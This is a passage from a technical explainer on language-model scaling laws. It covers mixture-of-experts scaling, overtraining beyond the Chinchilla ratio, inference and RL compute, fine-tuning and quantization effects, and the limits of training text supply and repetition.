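The fitted curves also have errors larger than this difference. Charles and colleagues fitted power laws with no floor. For ordinary training, the formula gives 2.20 nats at 4 billion parameters and 2.02 at 10 billion, while the measured losses were 2.22 and 2.09. The error grows with size, as one would expect if the real curve flattens towards a floor, though slightly wrong settings for the largest models would have a similar effect. The same fits predicted that four copies would overtake ordinary training before 10 billion parameters, but they had not done so by that size.

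Bandwidth probably matters most for a developer with several sites. In Charles and colleagues' simulation of training Llama 3.1, ordinary training needs a connection of about 127 gigabits per second between sites to spend half its time computing. Merging every 100 steps cuts this to 2 gigabits per second. For training to spend 95 percent of its time computing, merging every 100 steps cuts the requirement from 324 to 34 gigabits per second. Merging less often raises the loss, but by less in larger models. DiLoCo also worked better with large batches, so a developer could use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps.

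Researchers have continued to work on the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is about keeping such runs going through failures, and *LACCO* (2026) about communicating while the chips compute. The largest models in Charles and colleagues' comparison are still less than a fiftieth the size of PaLM. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) adds that most studies compare only loss and perplexity, and that researchers have hardly examined how well these models perform tasks after fine-tuning.

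## Do models that use only some of their parameters scale differently?

In a dense model such as PaLM, the number of parameters determines both how much memory the model needs and how much arithmetic it does for each token. A mixture-of-experts model stores all of its parameters but uses only some of them, the active parameters, for each token, so memory and arithmetic can vary separately. A scaling law for these models therefore needs at least one more variable than a law for dense models.

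### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all of the feed-forward layers are replaced by a set of separate networks, the experts, with a small router in front of them. Each token then goes through three steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
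2. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest weights.
3. It multiplies each expert's output by that expert's weight and adds the results.

With four experts, K = 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, the layer runs two experts and outputs 0.6 times one result plus 0.3 times the other. The weights also make the router trainable, because training can raise a weight slightly when its expert's output helped the prediction. The choice of expert is all or nothing, so it can't be adjusted in small steps like this.

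Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, because experts that receive more tokens learn faster and the router then scores them higher. Developers therefore add a penalty to the loss when tokens are spread unevenly, or reassign tokens so that every expert gets an equal share.

Mistral AI's announcement *Mistral Small 4* describes an open model with 128 experts, 4 of them active per token, and 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs about 238 gigabytes of memory, and its forward pass takes about 12 billion operations per token. The dense 14-billion-parameter model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) would need 28 gigabytes and 28 billion operations. Small 4 therefore needs over eight times the memory but less than half the arithmetic. Each token uses 5 percent of Small 4's parameters but only 3 percent of its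 experts, because every token also passes through the attention layers and other shared parts.

### A gain that shrank with size

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind, with up to 512 experts and 200 billion total parameters. They compared three kinds of router. One learned its weights and balanced the tokens, another learned by reinforcement learning, and the third learned nothing and assigned each token by its number in the vocabulary. The same formula fitted all three:

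log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit of adding experts departs from a power law at very low and very high counts. If c were zero, having ten times as many experts would lower the loss by the same percentage at every model size. For the best router, which balanced tokens across experts, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. With these values, having ten times as many experts lowers the loss by 8 percent at 100 million active parameters, 6 percent at 1 billion and 4 percent at 10 billion.

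By this formula, a 100-million-parameter model with 64 experts performs like a dense model of about 460 million, but a 10-billion-parameter model performs like one of only 21 billion. The gain disappears at 937 billion active parameters, or at about 85 billion with the other routers.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Their smallest, with 15 million active parameters, got more than 8,000 tokens per parameter, while a model at the 937-billion-parameter cut-off would get 0.14. They warned that the cut-offs apply only to this amount of text and should rise with longer training.

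### Varying the text and the experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which Clark and colleagues had kept the same as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Their "granularity", G, is the number of small experts that replace one full-sized expert. With G = 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token uses eight of them, so the active count stays the same but the router has many more combinations to choose from. They fitted over 100 runs with

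L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. By their constants, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the loss about as much as doubling the total parameters. Finer experts eventually stop paying off, because the router has to score every one of them.

The formula predicts that sparse models' advantage grows with scale when model size, amount of text and granularity are all chosen well. A dense model would need 20 times the compute to match a sparse one trained with 10^20 FLOP, and over 40 times to match one trained with more than 10^25. These multiples are doubtful, because the largest sparse models in the experiment had under 90 million active parameters, so no run can have used much more than 7 × 10^19 FLOP. The fitted floor on the loss is also only 0.47 nats, and a floor that is too low distorts the exponents.

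Krajewski and colleagues attribute Clark and colleagues' result to training every model size on the same amount of text. They argue that this undertrains all large models, and hurts sparse ones more because they need more text. The explanation is plausible, but with their own constants, their formulas don't reproduce the reversal and instead predict that the sparse model stays ahead at every size when trained on 130 billion tokens.

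Better evidence comes from a later experiment by much of the same team. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with 1 to 32 experts and up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their law lets the number of experts change both the constants and the exponents:

L = aÊ^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + bÊ^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the active count again. For any fixed number of experts, this reduces to the Chinchilla formula:

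Dense: L = 1.36 + 30.4/N^0.182 + 54.0/D^0.197

32 experts: L = 1.36 + 16.5/N^0.156 + 234.7/D^0.265

From these, one can work out how much of a dense model's reducible loss disappears when it gets 32 experts but keeps the same active size and training text:

| Active parameters | 130 billion tokens at every size | 20 tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15% | 7% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 10% |
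| 10 billion | 11% | 12% |

The gain shrinks as models grow when the amount of training text is fixed, as Clark and colleagues found, but it rises when the text grows with the model. The last row goes beyond the sizes tested, but the first two show how the fixed training length could have produced the 2022 result.

### A lower curve with almost the same slope

A sparse model saves the same fraction of compute at every scale if experts change only the constants of the scaling law, but the saving can grow or shrink with scale if they change the exponents. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, tries to clarify when adding experts mainly affects the constants.

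In Ludziejewski and colleagues' fit, both exponents change, but the changes nearly cancel. With the best split between parameters and text, the reducible loss falls with compute C as C^−0.094 for dense models and C^−0.098 for models with 32 experts. The sparse model matches a dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP using about 36 percent of the dense model's compute, and about 30 percent at 10^22 FLOP. This roughly threefold reduction grows slowly with compute and is much smaller than Krajewski and colleagues' twentyfold reduction.

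A test at larger scale gave a result between these two estimates. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a law that predicted a compute saving of over sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a model with small experts, about 3 percent of them active. The team behind the Ling models then trained such a model, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, on a trillion tokens. It slightly outperformed a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model that used about seven times the compute on the same text. Both models were trained on far more text than is compute-optimal for their size, so this measured result doesn't compare the best sparse model with the best dense one. Differences in the number and size of the experts probably explain some of the spread between the three estimates.

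Training settings can also bias such comparisons, as they did in the 2020 scaling law. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that a model with 32 experts needs a learning rate about 60 percent lower than a dense model with the same active size. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) extends rules for setting learning rate and batch size to models that activate only 1/64 of their experts, and reports that the usual formulas are inadequate there. Settings tuned on dense models could therefore make very sparse ones look worse than they are.

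### How sparse should a model be?

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define sparsity, S, as the share of experts that a token does not use. At Apple, they trained models with sparsity from 0 to 98 percent, using 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. With no limit on total size, sparser models had a lower loss at every budget. The best total size rose with sparsity and the best active size fell, which left more compute for training on additional text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in its own runs at five budgets. Abnar and colleagues' formula adds two terms to Chinchilla's:

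L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ × N^γ)

N is the total number of parameters, and 1−S is roughly the share that are active. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The fitted λ is negative, so the term containing c shrinks as the model becomes sparser.

These results count only arithmetic and ignore memory and communication between chips. For a fixed total size, the best sparsity lies between fully dense and extremely sparse. A model that is too dense runs out of compute after too few tokens, and one that is too sparse does too little computation on each token. The best sparsity rises with total size, and below about 500 million total parameters a dense model was best at most compute budgets.

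At a fixed total size, does more compute favour more sparsity or less? Abnar and colleagues' discussion states that it favours more, but their plots and appendix show the opposite. Ludziejewski and colleagues' law agrees with the plots. This is the best number of experts it gives for three amounts of memory, with room for a context of 16,000 tokens:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
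|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When compute is plentiful and memory is not, it pays to use every stored parameter on every token.

Sparse models can outperform dense ones even when memory is limited. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained three models with 1.1 billion total parameters and equal compute. One was dense, one had two experts and 709 million active parameters, and one had four experts and 426 million. Over a range of training lengths, the sparse models reached a lower loss because they could train on more tokens. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a model with E experts, where E is at most eight, will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens, which requires a large supply of text.

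Sparse models may also be slightly less capable than dense ones at the same loss. Abnar and colleagues found that models with the same loss did about equally well on tests of common sense and knowledge, whatever their sparsity, but sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token when answering. Writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters, which fits that explanation. The researchers caution that their models were small.

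### Tokens per which parameter?

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter becomes ambiguous when there are two parameter counts. These are Ludziejewski and colleagues' best configurations for 10^22 FLOP, with total sizes worked out from their formulas:

| Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
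| 1 | 18.8 billion | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 14.4 billion | about 82 billion | 115.8 billion | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 12.2 billion | about 266 billion | 136.9 billion | 11.2 | 0.5 |

Adding experts raises one ratio and lowers the other. Compute depends on the number of active parameters, so the ratio of tokens to active parameters is more useful for planning a budget, but it isn't constant either. With 32 experts, it falls from 37 at 10^20 FLOP to 11 at 10^22, because the best number of active parameters grows as C^0.63. Under Krajewski and colleagues' law, it falls from 44 at 100 million active parameters to 8 at a trillion. Both laws extrapolate far beyond their data, so the trend is uncertain, but neither supports using a ratio of 20 for a sparse model.

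Even specialists can confuse active and total parameter counts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes N in Krajewski and colleagues' formula as the active parameters, but they defined it as the total, which is 43 times larger in their main experiments.

### What a parameter count now indicates

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) tested how well total and active parameter counts predict the performance of sparse models. The total count accounted for 93 percent of the variation in performance, the active count for 64 percent, and the total count combined with sparsity for 98 percent. These percentages depend on which models the researchers compared, since a count that hardly varies between models cannot account for much of the variation in their performance. Among models with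 the same total number of parameters, those that activated more of their experts did better.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes an open model with 675 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. The company is now replacing it with Mistral Large 4. Mistral Large 3 has more total parameters than PaLM, which has 540 billion, but it uses about a thirteenth as many per token as PaLM and less than a quarter as many as GPT-3. Mistral Small 4 is larger than the dense 14-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by active parameters.

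A model's performance may not correspond to either its total or its active parameter count. The Ling model performed like a dense model with seven times its active parameters, which is about a third of its total. Estimating a model's loss also requires knowing how much text it trained on. With the same 675 billion parameters, Mistral Large 3 would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens and ten times that on 10 trillion.

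## Why are models trained past the compute-optimal point?

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would train on 160 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, on 15 trillion. The same compute, about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, could train a model with 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, at the 20-to-1 ratio, and the corrected formula predicts a lower loss for the larger model.

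The compute-optimal rule minimizes only the compute used for training. Using the model afterward also takes compute, and a smaller model needs less of it per token, so it can make sense to train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. This is called overtraining, although the model's loss keeps falling.

### Adding the cost of use

Processing a token for a user takes only a forward pass, or about 2N operations. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* therefore reverses Hoffmann and colleagues' problem. It fixes the loss that the model has to reach and looks for the parameters, N, and training tokens, D, that minimize the total compute:

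6ND + 2NS

S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, counting both prompts and answers.

As with the compute-optimal split, the best size is the one at which the saving from a slightly smaller model equals the cost of the extra text it needs to reach the same loss. With the cost of use included, this happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/3D)

If S is zero, this is the condition for the compute-optimal split. As S grows, the best model gets smaller and trains on more text. There is no general formula for the best N and D, so they have to be found numerically.

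A smaller model trained on more data can match a larger model's loss and take less compute to serve. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, has a loss of 1.974 nats by Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. Halving its size to 35 billion parameters raises the parameter term from 0.081 to 0.104, so the data term has to fall from 0.075 to 0.053 to keep the loss the same. That takes about 3.6 trillion training tokens and 30 percent more training compute. The smaller model then uses 70 billion fewer operations per served token, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens.

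With more use than that, an even smaller model can be better. By the same formula, all of these models reach Chinchilla's loss:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Served tokens for which this size is best | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 | close to none | |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.1 | 2.1 trillion | 6% |
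| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 9.4 trillion | 25% |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 2.0 | 41 trillion | 49% |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 3.3 | 141 trillion | 63% |

Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough, because the parameter term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss.

Small models save more money than a count of operations suggests. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* assumes that chips reach 50 percent of their top speed in training but only 1 percent when generating text. In one of its examples, a 70-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule serves 2 trillion tokens. Compared with other models of equal quality, it needs only 1.3 percent more operations than the one that needs the fewest, but costs 36 percent more than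 the cheapest. The 1 percent figure is pessimistic for a busy service, which can fetch the parameters once for many users.

The developer also has to guess S before training starts. If users leave for a competitor's better model after a month, the extra training was wasted.

### Does the loss stay predictable?

The lower rows of the table go far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, few of which had more than 100 tokens per parameter. To test longer training, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, with up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, or up to 10,000 for the smallest size. The loss kept falling and the average test score kept rising. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to the shorter runs predicts, so the 20-billion-parameter model in the table would probably need more than 16 trillion tokens.

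*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* is more encouraging. Its team trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, with between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. If the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are equal, it can be rewritten in terms of compute, C, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

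η is half of the original exponent, and a and b are constants. Changing M moves the curve up or down on log-log axes without changing its slope. The measured reducible losses did form nearly parallel lines.

The team then fitted the formula to just five small runs and used it to predict two large ones. One trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, which took over 300 times the compute of the five small runs combined. The other trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount. The errors in predicted loss were low across the runs. With a somewhat larger set of small runs, the team also predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tests to within one percentage point, though results on individual tests were harder to predict.

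One of the five small runs had 320 tokens per parameter, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. A developer who plans to overtrain should include some overtrained models in the fit. Neither experiment tested a model with tens of billions of parameters trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

According to the rewritten formula, with η at about 0.18, a model trained at 32 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters has a reducible loss about 20 percent higher than an optimal model trained with the same compute. At that ratio, matching the optimal model's loss takes 2.7 times the compute, but the resulting model has less than a third as many parameters.

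### What developers do

The ratios below come from the token counts in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* for the three small Llama models, and from Epoch AI's table of open models for the others:

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 1 trillion | 143 | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
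| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 14 trillion | 438 | 438 |

Within a family, developers often train models of different sizes on about the same text, so the smallest model gets the most training tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in its family, was trained on only about twice as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

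In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that training tokens per active parameter had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and that recent models were at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this growth comes from the move to sparse models. Kimi K2 has 484 tokens per active parameter but fewer per total parameter than Chinchilla. Scaling laws for sparse models recommend at most tens of tokens per active parameter for large runs, so Kimi K2 is still heavily overtrained by that standard.

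### Text that the model writes for itself

Reinforcement learning adds to the compute spent running a model even before it has users, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX, puts this compute at between 2N and 6N operations per generated token, depending on how many of the attempts the developer uses to update the parameters. Because it is proportional to N, it favours a smaller model trained for longer, as serving does.

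Models can generate a very large amount of text during reinforcement learning (RL). METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one set of tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that about a million of these were output. Ten million training attempts with that much output would produce 10 trillion tokens, two thirds as many as Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B.

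Users can also ask for several attempts at one question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fix the compute for answering and let smaller models try more often. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the compute Chinchilla uses for one. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 89 percent of the time. They fitted laws to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters and found that the best training length was far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained models far past the compute-optimal point, and these did better than the compute-optimal ones on their eight simple tasks. The measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the result matters most where someone can easily check the answers.

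### A hundred times overtrained?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention in passing that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times to save compute in reinforcement learning and deployment. The figure probably comes from Patel's earlier interview with Pope, whose company Patel has invested in.

Pope estimated on a blackboard how far past the compute-optimal point a frontier model is trained. He assumed that the total cost is lowest when pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving each cost about the same. After rough allowances for how inefficiently chips generate text, this meant about the same number of tokens for each. He guessed that one frontier model handles 50 million tokens per second for two months, or around 200 trillion, so pretraining would use about that many too. Patel had heard a rumour of 150 trillion pretraining tokens,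 which is close. Pope also guessed that such a model has 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla ratio gives 2 trillion tokens, about a hundredth of his estimate.

No developer has confirmed any of these inputs, and Pope himself warned of "big error bars". His assumption of equal costs does not lead to 100 by itself, either. When the two exponents are equal, the condition for the best size becomes

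M / M* = (1 + cost of use / cost of pretraining)^(1/α)

where M* is the compute-optimal ratio. If reinforcement learning and serving each cost as much as pretraining, the bracket equals 3. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, which average 0.36, then make the best ratio about 20 times the compute-optimal one. The smaller exponents that *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* fitted to all its runs, averaging 0.21, make it nearly 200 times. A factor of 100 is therefore plausible, but the calculation cannot distinguish it from 20.

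If the factor is right, overtraining has to save a lot of compute in use to be worthwhile. By the rewritten formula, a model trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter needs about 5.5 times the training compute of an optimal model with the same loss, and has a little under a quarter of its parameters.

### Harder to change afterwards

Developers rarely release a base model without further training, and longer pretraining may make that training less effective. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3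 trillion, by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on a set of science questions.

The copies came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters and found that it did more damage the longer the model had trained. Beyond some point, the damage grew faster than the base model improved. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. A lower rate does less damage but also limits what the model can learn from fine-tuning.

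Rounding the parameters can do similar damage. Developers often store each parameter in fewer bits after training, which is called quantization. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it takes only 4. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much this raises the loss and fitted

added loss = c × (D^γ / N^δ) × e^(−P/κ)

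where P is the number of bits and the other letters are positive constants. The fitted γ and δ are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so that the same rounding error destroys more of it.

Past some amount of text, more training therefore makes the quantized model worse. This is a problem because developers both quantize and overtrain models to make them cheaper to run. They can avoid some of the damage by rounding the parameters during training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding.

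It is uncertain how much either problem matters for large models. Kumar and colleagues mainly trained models of up to 220 million parameters, and checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. Springer and colleagues saw no drop after fine-tuning in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models may not have trained long enough to show one. They saw about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Roberts and colleagues also found overtrained models harder to fine-tune, but the models kept enough of their advantage that overtraining was still better when users sampled several answers.

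## What happens when new text runs short?

Under the Chinchilla rule, training text grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 41 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10^28 takes about 410 trillion. Training at 100 tokens per parameter with the same compute more than doubles both figures.

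### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public text written by people. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion and a 95 percent range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

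Much of that text is poor, but developers can train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from filtering experiments that 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use, and that repeating it in training is equivalent to having three to five times as much. These adjustments partly cancel out. Epoch AI, where the project was based, estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

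The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median estimate for when one training run will use the whole stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward by a year. At this rate of growth, doubling the supply would delay exhaustion by less than ten months. Adding private messages and closed social media might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy.

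An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on books and other curated sources, so the supply of good text was larger than it had seemed.

The newer forecast is hard to assess in 2026. The trend implies that the largest dataset this year would have about 58 trillion tokens. The largest figure in Epoch AI's 2025 table of open models was 18 trillion, while the 150 trillion rumoured for one frontier model would be half the effective stock. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports Elon Musk's claim that AI training had already used up essentially all human knowledge, but he gave no figures.

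New text runs short much sooner in other languages than in English. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web has under 7 trillion Chinese tokens before any filtering, less than half the number Meta used for Llama 3. Stan also reports that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

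### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes over the same text. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula approximates a simple sum, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes out. Each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, here about 6 percent, so the total approaches a limit:

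| Passes | Worth, in fresh passes | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |
| no limit | 16 | 0% |

In the largest comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of text already includes the benefit of repetition, so repeating text does not delay its forecast date any further.

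Muennighoff and colleagues discount parameters in the same way. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the available text lose value faster than repeated tokens, so under their formula slightly more of any extra compute should go to passes over the text than to model size. They tested this with 25 billion different tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla rule, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than the Chinchilla-sized model.

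They acknowledged a flaw in the formula. It implies that extra passes over the same text can never make a model worse, but in practice they can. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared runs on repeated text with runs of the same models on fresh text. About a quarter of the repeated-text runs they could check this way ended with a higher loss than after a single pass over the same text.

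They measured the value of repetition directly from those comparisons. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh text, in line with the older result. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D counts repeats. This comes to 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter, where the older formula still gives an average value of 86 percent, and to almost 11 at 300 tokens per parameter. The increase in loss, compared with fresh text, was nearly proportional to the number of extra passes times N/U. On a fixed collection of text, larger models therefore tolerate less repetition. With a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

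That is a problem for large models trained on a web that has stopped growing, though 2 billion parameters is far below the size of current models. Mixture-of-experts models may be affected more, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit to repeated text faster than dense ones. The order of repetition also matters. Chai and Xiong found that making all the passes over one part of the data before moving to the next part did much more damage than going through the whole collection each time.

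### Fixed text and free compute

Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, but a better recipe can get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for one using a fixed 200 million tokens of text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, adding more passes or more parameters eventually raised the loss because the models overfit the small training set. The lowest loss they reached with these settings was 3.75 nats.

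The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that only values the data keep reinforcing stay large. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models was 3.2. With weight decay, learning rate and passes all tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. They then trained several models on the same text, with different random starts and orderings, and averaged their predictions. This is called an ensemble. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. For ever larger ensembles of ever larger models, they estimated a limit of 3.17 nats, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match.

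Nobody can train an infinite ensemble, but five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave a measured saving of 3.75 times. A single model can also keep most of an ensemble's benefit while taking less compute to run. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on this text mixed with the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without the generated text.

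By the square-root rule, using five times less text would let the same supply support 27 times as much compute. But the five-model ensemble took roughly ten thousand times as much compute as a compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens. At that ratio, training on 40 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The experiments stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, so the claim that the saving persists at larger scales is a long extrapolation.

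The method is more practical where good text is scarce. An ensemble of eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained further on 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2 percent. Only about half of the gain over the default training on 4 billion tokens came from the ensemble, and the rest from smaller batches and repetition.

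### Filtering against quantity

Developers could also get more text by discarding less of it. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset, keeps 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in a copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Strict filtering makes sense when compute is limited, because the model will see only a fraction of the web anyway and has little capacity to spare for spam. With more compute, the model gets through all the filtered text and starts repeating it, when it could still learn something new from the discarded pages.

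Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reproduced this situation on a small scale. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text and applied five filters, the loosest of which kept half the text and the strictest 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes for many passes on each version and measured the loss on cleaner text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with the most compute, when it beat all five filters in models of 330 million parameters or more. A 15-million-parameter model did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. The larger models even learned something from added documents whose words were in random order.

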